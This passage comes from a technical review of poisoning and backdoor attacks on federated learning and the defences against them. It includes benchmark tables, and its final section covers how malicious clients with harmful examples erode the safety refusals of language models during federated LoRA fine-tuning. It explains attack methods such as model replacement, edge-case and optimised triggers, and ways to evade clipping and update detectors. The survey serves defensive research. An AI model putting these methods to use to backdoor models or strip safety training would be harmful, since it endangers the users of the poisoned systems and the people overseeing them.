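| FLTrust | 98 | 91 | 74 | 69 | 92 | 72 |
| Centred clipping | 90 | 87 | 72 | 66 | 67 | 62 |
| DnC | 95 | 79 | 75 | 64 | 83 | 70 |
| Bucketing with Krum | 52 | 45 | 56 | 45 | 39 | 41 |
| SignGuard | 97 | 95 | 75 | 63 | 74 | 66 |
| Auror | 92 | 89 | 71 | 59 | 74 | 56 |
| FoolsGold | 56 | 44 | – | – | 70 | – |
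| Norm clipping | 90 | 93 | 69 | 72 | 78 | 65 |
| CRFL | 89 | 87 | 49 | 58 | 69 | 51 |
| DeepSight | 97 | 95 | – | – | 66 | 53 |
| FLAME | 98 | 93 | 75 | 60 | 77 | 67 |

When data was divided evenly among clients, most defences handled the data attacks well. Skewed data most hurt the defences that select or discard whole updates. On CIFAR-10, Krum lost 24 points of accuracy, FLAME and Bulyan about 15 each, and SignGuard and Multi-Krum about 12 each. The geometric median lost almost nothing, because it gives every client some weight and so still uses updates from honest clients with unusual data.

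Zhang and colleagues recommend including Krum and Multi-Krum where data poisoning is a concern, because attacks rarely achieved their specific aim against them on CIFAR-10. But when clients have very different data, Krum could reduce accuracy more than the attack would. With skewed CIFAR-10 data, Krum averaged 50% accuracy under the data attacks, compared with 62% for plain averaging.

Bucketing did worse than plain averaging in every column, although Karimireddy and colleagues had shown that it can improve Krum. There may have been too many attackers. With 4 attackers among 20 clients and groups of two, up to 4 of the 10 groups can contain an attacker. Krum's guarantee requires more than 10 groups when 4 contain an attacker, so it no longer applies.

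FLTrust did best against forged updates on both datasets, but it uses clean data held on the server. In the benchmark, this data came from the same distribution as the clients' data, which is the most favourable case for FLTrust. DeepSight was among the most accurate on MNIST, but its aggregation took about 1.7 million times as long as plain averaging.

### Defences built for label flipping

Jebreel and colleagues designed LFighter, which uses only the parameters that feed the outputs for the two classes involved in a label flip. When a network trains on an example, the error signal at each output is the predicted probability minus the label, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If a model gives a picture of a dog a probability of 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat, an honest client's error signals are −0.4 for dog and +0.4 for cat. For a client that has relabelled the picture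 as a cat, the signals are +0.6 and −0.6, so its training pushes both outputs the opposite way from the honest client's.

In a large network, the difference between honest and tampered updates is hard to find when whole updates are compared. Jebreel and colleagues had one client train a network with 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10, first with the correct labels and then with cats relabelled as dogs. The two complete gradients had almost the same length and differed in direction by 0.41 degrees. For the parameters feeding the cat and dog outputs, the angle was 115 degrees, and the tampered gradient was nearly three times as long as the honest one.

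They then tested LFighter with up to 50% attackers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDB film reviews. On evenly divided MNIST data, every method except FoolsGold performed well with up to 40% attackers, even plain averaging, so the test was too easy to show which defences were better. CIFAR-10 was harder. When the data was mildly skewed (a Dirichlet parameter of 1), every method except LFighter got worse as the number of attackers grew.

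Jebreel and colleagues present most of these results in charts, but they also give the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean for the attacked class's accuracy during training, which shows how much it varied. On the skewed CIFAR-10 data, this ratio rose from 0.14 without an attack to 0.38 with 50% attackers under plain averaging, and from 0.14 to 0.17 under LFighter. On evenly divided CIFAR-10 data, LFighter's ratio rose from 0.14 with 40% attackers to 0.24 with 50%, so it became less stable near its limit. On skewed MNIST data with 10% attackers, plain averaging was slightly steadier than LFighter.

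LFighter needs honest clients to make up at least half of those that hold the attacked class. If each client has only one class, there must instead be fewer attackers than honest clients holding the class that the attackers relabel their data as. The server also needs rough information about how the data is divided among clients, because LFighter uses a different clustering method when the division is extremely skewed.

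Xiong and colleagues claim that their defence, FedLAD, can cope even when most clients are attackers. They tested it with ten clients, of which 20% to 80% swapped two labels. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and AG_NEWS (a set of news articles), all with skewed data. The attack success rate was lower with FedLAD than with the five other defences they tested, which included the median, the trimmed mean and Krum.

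Xiong and colleagues state in their abstract that attack success stays low with up to 80% malicious clients. In their detailed results, however, it rose sharply once more than 50% of clients were malicious on CIFAR-10 and AG_NEWS, and once more than 70% were malicious on CIFAR-100. They suggest that the threshold was higher on CIFAR-100 because two flipped labels matter less among 100.

The FedLAD experiments also leave out plain averaging. That is the most important comparison, because the rule as written should remove almost no clients when models are large, and so should give nearly the same result as averaging them all.

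Newer defences also focus on the last layer. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) describes one, FLGT, which builds a trust signal from similarities between last-layer updates, then identifies suspicious updates and rescales them.

### Harm to one class or group

With 100 equally common classes, a model that misclassifies every example of one class loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. An operator would have to check recall for each class to notice, and the server may not have enough labelled data to do so.

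The attack success rate can also miss harm to the model. In Jebreel and colleagues' test with one class per client, attacks rarely succeeded against the coordinate-wise median, but the model was poor because the median discarded most of the honest clients' contributions. If an attack aims to have sevens labelled as ones, the rate does not count sevens that a poor model mistakes for other digits.

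Other attacks leave the labels unchanged and make the model less fair. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simulated such an attack with 100 clients on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. In each round, 20 clients took part, and 20% of those were malicious. The malicious clients swapped the recorded racial group (African-American or other) in their data. Fairness was measured by comparing how often the model gave a positive prediction to people in each group whose true label was positive.

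With skewed data, the attack lowered the accuracy of plain averaging only from 65.5% to 64.9%, but it widened the gap between the groups from 15 to 41 percentage points. An operator watching accuracy would probably miss the attack. By comparison, forged updates lowered accuracy to 53.3%, little better than guessing.

Li and colleagues propose GuardFed, a defence that gives the server a small clean dataset and expands it with synthetic records. The server scores each client on how closely its update agrees with a model trained on that data and on how equally the client's model treats the two groups. It then averages only the updates from clients that score above a threshold. In the skewed setting, the gap was 5 points without the attack and 0.4 with it.

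That result is encouraging, but it is odd that a model became fairer under an attack on fairness. The gap also shrank with the coordinate-wise median, from 19 points before the attack to 14 after it. Some of the difference between methods may therefore be due to chance. GuardFed also needs clean records that include each person's group, which many operators don't have or may not be allowed to collect.

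### Attacks and defences side by side

The next table gives results for particular pairs. Arrows point from the result without an attack to the result with it, and percentages are accuracy unless otherwise noted. "Not tested" means that no study named in the table tested the pair, though others may have.

| Attack | Defence | Setting | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs relabelled as cats | Plain averaging | CIFAR-10, even data, 30% malicious | Dog recall falls by 49.5 points to 19.7% | Tolpegin and colleagues |
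| Label flipping | Average over FLPoison's defences | CIFAR-10, all settings | 71.2% → 70.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Label flipping | Plain averaging | CIFAR-10, 50% malicious | 67.3% → 31.8% | *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* |
| Label flipping | Krum | Fashion-MNIST, 50% malicious | 86.2% → 43.2% | *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* |
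| Label flipping | Loss-based clustering | Fashion-MNIST, 50% malicious | 88.9% → 88.7% | *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* |
| Dogs relabelled as cats | LFighter | CIFAR-10, mild skew, 50% malicious | Variation in dog accuracy 0.14 → 0.17 | Jebreel and colleagues |
| Two labels swapped | FedLAD | CIFAR-10, skewed, 20% to 80% malicious | Attack success rises sharply above 50% malicious | Xiong and colleagues |
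| Racial group swapped | Plain averaging | COMPAS, skewed, 20% malicious | Gap between groups 15 → 41 points | Li and colleagues |
| Racial group swapped | FLTrust | COMPAS, even data, 20% malicious | Gap between groups 10 → 20 points | Li and colleagues |
| Racial group swapped | GuardFed | COMPAS, skewed, 20% malicious | Gap between groups 5 → 0.4 points | Li and colleagues |
| Racial group swapped | Krum, LFighter or FedLAD | – | Not tested | – |
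| Forged updates | LFighter or FedLAD | – | Not tested | – |

### Comparison with plain averaging

FLPoison tests defences on eight combinations of dataset, algorithm and division of the data. Under the data attacks, norm clipping was the only defence with higher accuracy than plain averaging in all eight. In five, its lead was under one percentage point, which could be chance. It also did little to stop the attacks, which on MNIST succeeded 75.6% of the time against norm clipping and 76.7% against plain averaging.

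The geometric median and FLTrust each beat plain averaging in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by more. Both were less accurate than it on skewed MNIST data under FedSGD. The geometric median is more practical than FLTrust for poisoned data because it needs no clean dataset, but it was slightly less accurate than plain averaging under forged updates on MNIST.

These comparisons probably make plain averaging look worse than it would against flipped labels alone, because some of the hybrid attacks also enlarge their updates and plain averaging doesn't limit update size.

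In the experiments that used only flipped labels, no defence beat plain averaging in every setting. LFighter came closest, but in Peng and colleagues' tests it did worse than plain averaging when the clients' data was most skewed. An operator choosing between the two would have to judge how skewed the clients' data is without seeing it.

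## Experiments on backdoors

Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether simple defences can stop backdoors. In the FLPoison benchmark, backdoors planted through poisoned data alone succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

### The first exchange, 2018 to 2020

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* introduced model replacement. The attacker trains a model that contains the backdoor, then scales up its difference from the shared model to cancel out the averaging. With ten clients of equal weight, the attacker multiplies the difference by ten. Once training has nearly converged, the honest clients' updates are close to zero, so the averaged model is almost identical to the attacker's.

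A single malicious client achieved 100% success this way after taking part in only one round. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, attackers who controlled the updates their clients sent needed 8 malicious clients for 50% success, while attackers who only poisoned their data needed 400.

Sun and colleagues responded in 2019 with a more realistic test. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people in the EMNIST dataset, with 30 clients in each round. The attackers tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. Unlike in earlier work, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of those 7s. The attack depended heavily on the number of attackers and weakened when they made up less than 1% of clients. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped it with almost no loss of accuracy, even though the attackers knew the limit and stayed within it. A limit of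 5 did not stop it on its own, but adding a little noise helped.

With 30 equally weighted clients, a limit of 3 lets one attacker move the average by at most 0.1. Sun and colleagues did not claim to have tried the strongest attack within that limit. They pointed out that an attacker might compute the most harmful permitted update directly, or plan across several rounds.

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, repeated the experiment and extended it to text. On EMNIST digits, a clipping limit of 5 with weak noise cut the backdoor's success rate from about 88% to 16%. Success rates stayed higher on text. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time with a limit of 10. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled by mood, the backdoor worked 43% of the time with clipping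 alone and 35% with clipping and noise.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, answered with edge-case backdoors. These use inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that hardly ever occur in anyone's data. Formally, each input has a probability of at most $p$, for some small $p > 0$. One of their backdoors labels photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and another labels positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

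In the simplest version, which is pure data poisoning, the attacker mixes edge-case examples with ordinary ones and trains normally. In two stronger versions, the attacker also keeps the trained model within a set distance of the shared one, so clipping has little effect. In one of these, the attacker enlarges the update as far as that distance allows. Wang and colleagues report that edge-case backdoors worked when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious and could get past clipping, weak noise, Krum and Multi-Krum, but they don't claim that the attack beats every defence.

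The results from 2019 and 2020 are compatible. In the digit experiment, honest clients had examples that contradicted the backdoor, and training on them kept correcting the model. Almost no client has examples that contradict an edge-case backdoor. This rarity also limits the attack's reach, since few people will ever trigger the fault, but they may all belong to one small group, such as people with an uncommon style of handwriting. A filter strict enough to exclude the attackers would probably also exclude honest clients from that group.

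### Split triggers

The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) splits a trigger among several malicious clients. Each client trains on images that contain one piece, and the attacker later uses the whole trigger to activate the backdoor. The attack's designers reported that it was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than an attack by a single attacker with the full trigger. DBA became a standard test for defences.

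Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, point out that this comparison changes both the trigger and the number of attackers. In 875 paired training runs, they compared one attacker with the full trigger, four attackers with the full trigger, and four attackers with one piece each. Adding attackers raised attack success by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the setting. When both versions had the same tuning, splitting the trigger among the four attackers changed success by −16.5 to +18.5 points.

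They also reproduced the original DBA result. After 100 rounds of honest training, the backdoor's success rate was 8.5 points higher when four attackers had split the trigger between them than when a single attacker had acted once. But when the same four attackers each used the full trigger, the gap was 22.8 points, and one attacker who acted four times came within 6.1 points of those four, so most of the advantage came from the number of poisoned updates.

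Splitting the trigger changed what the model learned. In models trained on pieces, the response to the best single piece was a median of 86% of the response to the full trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. A test that uses only the full trigger could therefore miss a piece that still works. Lian and colleagues found no test of single pieces in 15 papers that had used DBA to evaluate attacks or defences.

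### Triggers fitted to the model

With a fixed trigger, the attacker picks an arbitrary pattern, such as a white square, and relies on training with poisoned data to connect it with the wrong label. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also tests two attacks that optimise the trigger. In A3FL, a malicious client uses the shared model to search for a small patch that already pushes images towards the label the attacker wants. In IBA, the attackers train a second network to generate the trigger. They then poison their data with this trigger, so training only has to strengthen a response that the model partly has.

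These attackers need to read the shared model, update the trigger as training proceeds and distribute it among themselves. A group of colluding organisations could do this, but the attacker whom Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones could not, because that attacker tampers with the data once and never sees the model.

Other attacks are designed to make a backdoor last. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) explains that Neurotoxin exploits the parts of a network that change little during training, so honest clients are less likely to overwrite the backdoor. Chameleon ties the poisoned images to related ones using contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent some images as similar and others as different. Both attacks require control of the client's training as well as its data.

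### The BackFed measurements

Dao and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, and trained on ten clients per round. They started from a model with 74% accuracy after 2,000 rounds of honest training, and gave each defence 300 more rounds to settle before the attack. Ten of the clients then attacked for 300 rounds, poisoning 20 of every 64 images in each batch whenever the server selected them. The poisoned images made up about 3% of all the training data. Each round had one malicious client on average, and about a third of rounds had none.

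The table gives attack success in percent, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The last column covers a different attack, in which all the malicious clients take part in a single round and enlarge their updates. A dash means that BackFed gives no result. In BackdoorIndicator, the server adds a small task built on unusual images to the model and checks the returned models on that task.

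| Defence | Fixed trigger | Split trigger | Edge cases | A3FL | IBA | One round, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 59.5 | 16.2 | 50.7 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 42.3 | 57.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 81.0 | 61.6 | 54.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 23.3 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 100.0 | 75.8 |
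| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 3.4 | 35.4 | 60.5 | 100.0 | – |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 22.6 | 14.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Robust Learning Rate | 11.3 | 23.4 | 2.8 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 0.0 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 9.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 49.6 | 58.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | – |
| DeepSight | 68.2 | 24.3 | 49.7 | 96.9 | 100.0 | – |
| FLDetector | 51.9 | 30.4 | 41.9 | 93.5 | 100.0 | – |
| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6 | 2.1 | 24.4 | 17.2 | 100.0 | – |

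Several defences did worse than plain averaging against the fixed trigger, and FLAME's detection figures suggest why. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of all updates were malicious, but only 4.1% of the updates FLAME removed were, so removing updates at random would have been more accurate. FLAME mostly removed honest clients, which gave the attackers more weight.

The server's learning rate may explain part of the trimmed mean's poor result. This rate controls how far the server moves the model towards the clients' average in each round. Dao and colleagues set it to 0.1 for the defences that use a server learning rate, and found that a backdoor takes longer to plant when the rate is low. A rule that moves the model the full distance in each round would look worse for that reason alone.

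Multi-Krum identified about 83% of the malicious updates, but the researchers gave it the number of malicious updates in each round. Even so, it found only 26% of them for the fixed trigger on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, and 2% for edge cases. DeepSight, by contrast, found 94% of fixed-trigger updates on FEMNIST but only 10% on CIFAR-10. Because the two defences ranked differently on the two datasets, neither ranking reliably predicts which would work better on a third.

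According to the paper's commentary, A3FL and IBA defeated every detector. BackdoorIndicator nevertheless held A3FL to 17.2%, largely by rejecting nearly all clients' updates. It flagged 93.5% of the malicious updates, but only 12.9% of the updates it flagged were malicious, about the same share as if the server had flagged every update. In rounds with no attacker, its false positive rate was 99.1%, and the model's accuracy was 61.3%.

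Robust Learning Rate has a similar problem. It has some of the lowest attack success rates in the table, and on FEMNIST it held A3FL to 0.2%. But in a test without attackers, a model trained with it reached only 27.9% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. Attack success rates were also unstable under this defence. The edge-case attack's rate averaged 2.8% at the end of the attack, but it reached 100% in at least one round and stayed above 50% for 133 rounds after the attack.

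Krum is the best of the remaining rules against repeated attacks on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy in the same test without attackers was 68.2%. However, IBA succeeded every time against Krum, and edge-case attacks succeeded 96.5% of the time on FEMNIST, so Dao and colleagues are too generous when they call Krum reliable against repeated attacks.

### One large update or many small ones

The trimmed mean let through 82.6% of the repeated fixed-trigger attack but only 0.8% of the attack with enlarged updates. Krum let through 5.1% of the first attack and 75.8% of the second. The results are opposite because the two attacks work differently.

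An attacker with only one round must send a large update to outweigh the honest clients. Clipping removes most of the excess, and trimming removes the extreme values. An attacker with 300 rounds can send updates of ordinary size. In BackFed, two thirds of each malicious client's images are untampered, so much of its update is useful training. The small remainder pushes the model in the same direction each round, and a limit on update size does little to stop about 300 such pushes.

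Krum picks one update near the middle of the group. When a round has one malicious client among ten, that client's update seldom has the closest neighbours, so it rarely enters the model. In the attack with enlarged updates, several malicious clients send similar updates in the same round, and Dao and colleagues think that this leads Krum to pick one of them. Krum's guarantee covers at most three attackers in a round of ten. The weakness also depends on the task, since the same attack succeeded only 0.6% of the time on handwritten characters.

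Defences that combine both approaches have a mixed record. FLAME groups updates by direction and also clips them, yet the fixed trigger succeeded against it 84.2% of the time in BackFed. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Lian and colleagues, with four attackers among 100 clients and the full trigger, the success rate was 27.7% against FLAME, 20.6% against FLTrust, 9.4% against Multi-Krum and 71.5% against clipping with noise. Those attackers did more than tamper with data. They also made six passes through their data per round while honest clients made two, which probably made their updates easier to distinguish.

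### How long backdoors last

A backdoor fades after the attack because honest clients keep training on correct labels. BackFed measures its lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack in which its success rate stays above 50%, up to 299. With a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, the backdoor lasted 263 rounds under plain averaging, 127 under norm clipping, 20 under the trimmed mean and 6 under the median. The low server learning rate slows both the planting and the forgetting of a backdoor, so these figures partly reflect that setting. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

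Optimised triggers lasted longer. IBA lasted all 299 rounds under plain averaging and every robust rule except Robust Learning Rate, where it lasted 68. On FEMNIST, edge cases lasted longer than the fixed trigger, at 198 rounds compared with 48 under plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of edge cases under plain averaging peaked at 50.5% and no lifespan was recorded, but they lasted 26 rounds under the median, 39 under the geometric median and 133 under Robust Learning Rate.

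How much Neurotoxin and Chameleon helped attackers depended on whether the malicious clients trained on the same data. When their data differed, the clients' updates concentrated on different parts of the network, and training by honest clients erased the backdoor more easily. Earlier tests often gave all attackers the same dataset. One person running many fake phones could arrange this, but hospitals with separate archives might not.

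Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, developed an attack designed to reduce this fading. The attacker uses their own data to simulate several rounds of honest training, then chooses the update whose backdoor best survives them. In a test where the server used norm clipping, 100 of 20,000 updates were malicious, all in the first 500 rounds. The backdoor still worked 60% of the time at the end of training, compared with 20% for an ordinary attack. Wen and colleagues report that the attack does not break other defences, and the attacker needs full control of the update.

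Backdoors may last longer in language models. Dao and colleagues used model replacement to attack models that predict the next word and models that classify tweets by mood, and the backdoors' success rate stayed above 95% for the full 200 rounds they measured after the attack. There is little evidence on persistence elsewhere, because 12 of the 19 studies of coordinated backdoors that Lian and colleagues reviewed never measured success after the attackers had left.

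### Tests from 2026

Few new defences face optimised triggers. *Color Matters* (2026) observes that researchers still test most defences against a narrow range of fixed ones.

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) compares 13 defences against attacks that include A3FL, IBA and Neurotoxin. Most of its experiments concern peer-to-peer training, in which clients exchange models with their neighbours without a server. The paper also proposes ABALANCE, in which a client rejects any neighbour's model that is too far from its own. The permitted distance adapts to how varied the received models are and shrinks over time. Overall, the paper finds that existing defences fail with as few as 15% malicious clients, especially when data differs between clients.

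For comparison, Bouchiha and colleagues also ran attacks with a central server. Multi-Krum and FLAME kept the attack success rate between 16% and 21%, compared with up to 84% for the weaker defences (norm clipping, clipping with noise, and DeepSight). FLAME did well here but badly in BackFed. The experiments used different shares of attackers, datasets and settings, any of which could explain the difference, and neither experiment isolates the cause.

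*When Does Trust Help?* (2026) tested defences that weight clients by trust, using a system for detecting network intrusions. On one dataset, the defences lowered a strong backdoor's success rate from 99.9% to between 40% and 59%. On another, the same trigger defeated every method. The paper concludes that such defences force attackers to use larger and more detectable triggers but do not prevent backdoors.

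The server can also try to repair the finished model. Lian and colleagues gave the server 100 clean images and tested three methods. Fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that clean images don't use, left the backdoors in place, as did further training on the clean images. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, reduced the attack's success rate to between 12% and 58% but lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. After Neural Cleanse, the attack succeeded 58.4% of the time with a trigger split across the corners of the image, compared with 35.4% with a full trigger.

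### Attack and defence pairs from several studies

The next table adds pairs missing from the BackFed table. Percentages are attack success rates, and arrows point from the undefended result to the defended one.

| Attack | Defence | Setting | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 7s labelled as 1s, forged updates | Clipping at 5 with weak noise | EMNIST | About 88% → 16% | Naseri and colleagues |
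| Three text backdoors, forged updates | Clipping at 10 | Reddit comments | 60% to 70% remains | Naseri and colleagues |
| Edge cases | Krum | FEMNIST, 10% malicious | 91.6% → 96.5% | Dao and colleagues |
| A3FL | Krum | FEMNIST, 10% malicious | 60.1% → 3.4% | Dao and colleagues |
| IBA | Robust Learning Rate | FEMNIST, 10% malicious | 97.6% → 73.9% | Dao and colleagues |
| Split trigger, compact | Multi-Krum | CIFAR-10, 4% malicious | 3.0% remains | Lian and colleagues |
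| Split trigger, compact | FLTrust | CIFAR-10, 4% malicious | 6.6% remains | Lian and colleagues |
| Split trigger, compact | Clipping with weak noise | CIFAR-10, 4% malicious | 60.7% remains | Lian and colleagues |
| Update planned to outlast honest training | Norm clipping | 0.5% of updates malicious | 60% at the end of training | Wen and colleagues |
| A3FL or IBA | FLTrust | – | Not tested in these studies | – |

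The last row has a gap because both BackFed and BackDFL exclude defences that need clean data on the server. FLTrust did well against forged updates in FLPoison, so it would be useful to know how it performs against optimised triggers.

### Triggers that work on a clean model

Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers succeeded on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any malicious client had poisoned the model. These triggers would therefore still work if an aggregation rule removed every malicious update, because that would leave the model that honest clients would have trained alone. BackdoorIndicator flagged 99.3% of the malicious updates in the IBA attack, but the attack's success rate was still 100%.

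The trigger in such cases acts as an adversarial example, a small change to an input that makes a normally trained model misclassify it. Wang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a model with this weakness is also open to backdoors. The calculation for a network's first layer gives the idea. The layer multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix of parameters $W$. If adding $\epsilon$ to the input would fool the model, a change to the parameters can have the same effect on the unaltered input:

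$$(W+\Delta)\,x = W(x+\epsilon), \qquad \Delta = \frac{W\epsilon\,x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

The smaller the $\epsilon$ that fools the model, the smaller the $\Delta$ that plants the backdoor, so a clipping limit would have to be very tight to block it. The change also barely affects the model's output on inputs nearly at right angles to $x$, which helps explain why unusual inputs make good targets. A model with no such backdoors would have to resist adversarial examples, which nobody knows how to achieve in general.

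Poisoning therefore does not account for all of IBA's measured success. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* points out that pixel triggers require the attacker to alter the input when the model is used, and that such an attacker could fool an untampered model too. Benchmarks should report how often the trigger works on a clean model and count only the increase over that rate as the effect of poisoning.

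A rule that only selects or reweights updates cannot reduce the attack's success below that clean-model rate unless the training itself makes the model less sensitive to the trigger. FLIP, for example, has clients reconstruct possible triggers and train on images that contain them, so it is not a server-side rule. A server with enough clean data could try something similar after each round, but none of these experiments tested that against IBA.

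Filtering updates can help more against backdoors that need no change to the input, such as one that affects all green cars or a rare style of handwriting, because the attacker usually needs poisoned training to create the fault. But on FEMNIST, edge-case backdoors succeeded at least 88% of the time against every aggregation rule in BackFed except Robust Learning Rate.

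## Experiments on federated fine-tuning of language models

Hospitals or companies that cannot pool their text can still adapt a language model together. They start from a model trained on general text, and each client trains it further on its own examples of instructions and good answers, which is called instruction tuning.

### Training small added matrices

A model with billions of parameters is too large to send back and forth in every round, so clients usually train with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves each large matrix $W$ of the original model unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

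$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor, unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Clients send only $A$ and $B$ to the server.

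The server normally averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, although only their product affects the model. If one client sends $A = B = 1$ and another sends $A = B = -1$, both products are 1, but both averages are 0 and the model doesn't change. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that attackers who forge updates can exploit this, because the server never checks the product, which can be harmful even when both matrices look ordinary. Clients that only hold tampered data can't choose their matrices so freely.

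Some earlier defences, including LFighter and FoolsGold, can't be applied here because they examine the parameters that feed the output for each class. Free text has no short list of classes, and LoRA usually leaves the output layer unchanged. A poisoned example can also be fluent and factually correct, and harmful only because it answers a request the model should refuse. Accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't measure that harm.

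### Clients with unsafe examples

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) reported the first attack of this kind in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*. Ten clients with 500 examples each fine-tuned Llama2-7B with a LoRA rank of 32 for 100 rounds, with three clients taking part in each round. Three of the ten held harmful requests paired with harmful answers, but otherwise trained normally. These examples came either from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or from another language model.

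The researchers then gave the finished model harmful requests from a test set called AdvBench. MD-Judge, a language model that classifies responses, rated 66.2% of the model's responses safe when there was no attack. This fell to 26.0% when the malicious clients held BeaverTails data and 11.4% when they held generated data, while the model's helpfulness score barely changed.

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, repeated the design with newer models and a rank of 8. With Llama3.1-8B, two malicious clients in ten were enough to cut the share of safe responses from 75.8% to 20.8%. The table compares the two studies' results when three clients in ten are malicious, the honest clients hold LMSYS-Chat conversations and the malicious ones hold BeaverTails data. A dash means the study's comparison doesn't include that method.

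| Defence | Safe responses, Llama2-7B, Ye and colleagues | Safe responses, Llama3.1-8B, Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain averaging | 66.2% | 75.8% |
| Plain averaging | 26.0% | 14.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 23.9% | – |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4% | 11.4% |
| Krum | 27.9% | – |
| Multi-Krum | – | 20.6% |
| DnC | 25.4% | 16.9% |
| FoolsGold | 25.0% | 18.1% |
| FLAME | – | 18.5% |
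| Safety training after the last round | 84.2% | – |
| Classifier trained on labelled updates | – | 77.1% |

None of the robust aggregation rules came close to restoring safety. Ye and colleagues report in their abstract that existing defences gave an improvement of at most 4%, but that figure is too low. In one setting, DnC raised the score on a simpler test, which looks for telltale phrases, from 30.6% to 45.6%. The score without an attack was 79.0%, however, so the paper's conclusion still holds.

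However, the experimental design put these rules at a great disadvantage. When the server draws three clients from ten and three of the ten are malicious, attackers hold a majority in 18% of rounds. With only three clients, Krum's guarantee doesn't cover even one attacker. Ye and colleagues also tested 50 and 100 clients with the same share of malicious clients, and only 10.8% and 14.0% of responses were safe under Krum. Those results address the problem of small rounds only if the server also drew more clients per round.

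### Why the unsafe updates look normal

Ye and colleagues offer a more basic explanation. Honest clients teach the model to answer questions in detail, and malicious clients teach it to do the same for harmful questions, so both push it towards answering instead of refusing. In a test with four malicious clients among ten, the updates did not form clusters by similarity, and Krum gave two honest clients no weight.

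Evidence from outside federated training supports this explanation. *DataShield* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. The model still recognises harmful requests but becomes more willing to comply with requests in general.

Tao and colleagues nevertheless found that a simple classifier could tell malicious updates from honest ones. They trained it on labelled updates, using only the changes to the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer. The two findings are compatible, because the classifier learns from labels which small differences matter, whereas Krum and clustering have to pick those out from all the ordinary differences between clients without labels.

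The labels are also the method's main weakness, because the classifier learned from other examples in the datasets used for the attacks. The experiment therefore doesn't show that it would recognise a new kind of tampering. The method also requires clients to start LoRA from the same random seed as the classifier's training runs. Tao and colleagues expect the classifier to transfer poorly to other models, and its precision fell as the shared model changed during training.

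Their best version avoids this drift by having each client train a second set of LoRA matrices, used only for detection, from a fixed starting point. With Qwen2.5-7B, it kept 96.9% of responses safe, compared with 58.5% and 56.7% for the two versions without the extra matrices. A client with poisoned data but correct software would train both sets on the same data, but an attacker who controls the software could train the second set on clean data and pass the check. *Safe-FCL* (2026), a later detector for models that learn a series of tasks, still needs labelled malicious updates.

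### Safety training at the end

In Ye and colleagues' own defence, the server fine-tunes the shared model after the last round, without trying to identify the attackers. It trains for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, some pairing ordinary questions with helpful answers and others pairing harmful requests with safe answers.

The source of those examples matters a great deal. In the setting shown in the table, the share of safe responses rose from 26.0% to 44.2% with an existing dataset, to 72.9% with examples written by the damaged model itself, and to 84.2% with examples from another language model. In a harder setting, the existing dataset raised the share only from 5.8% to 13.3%.

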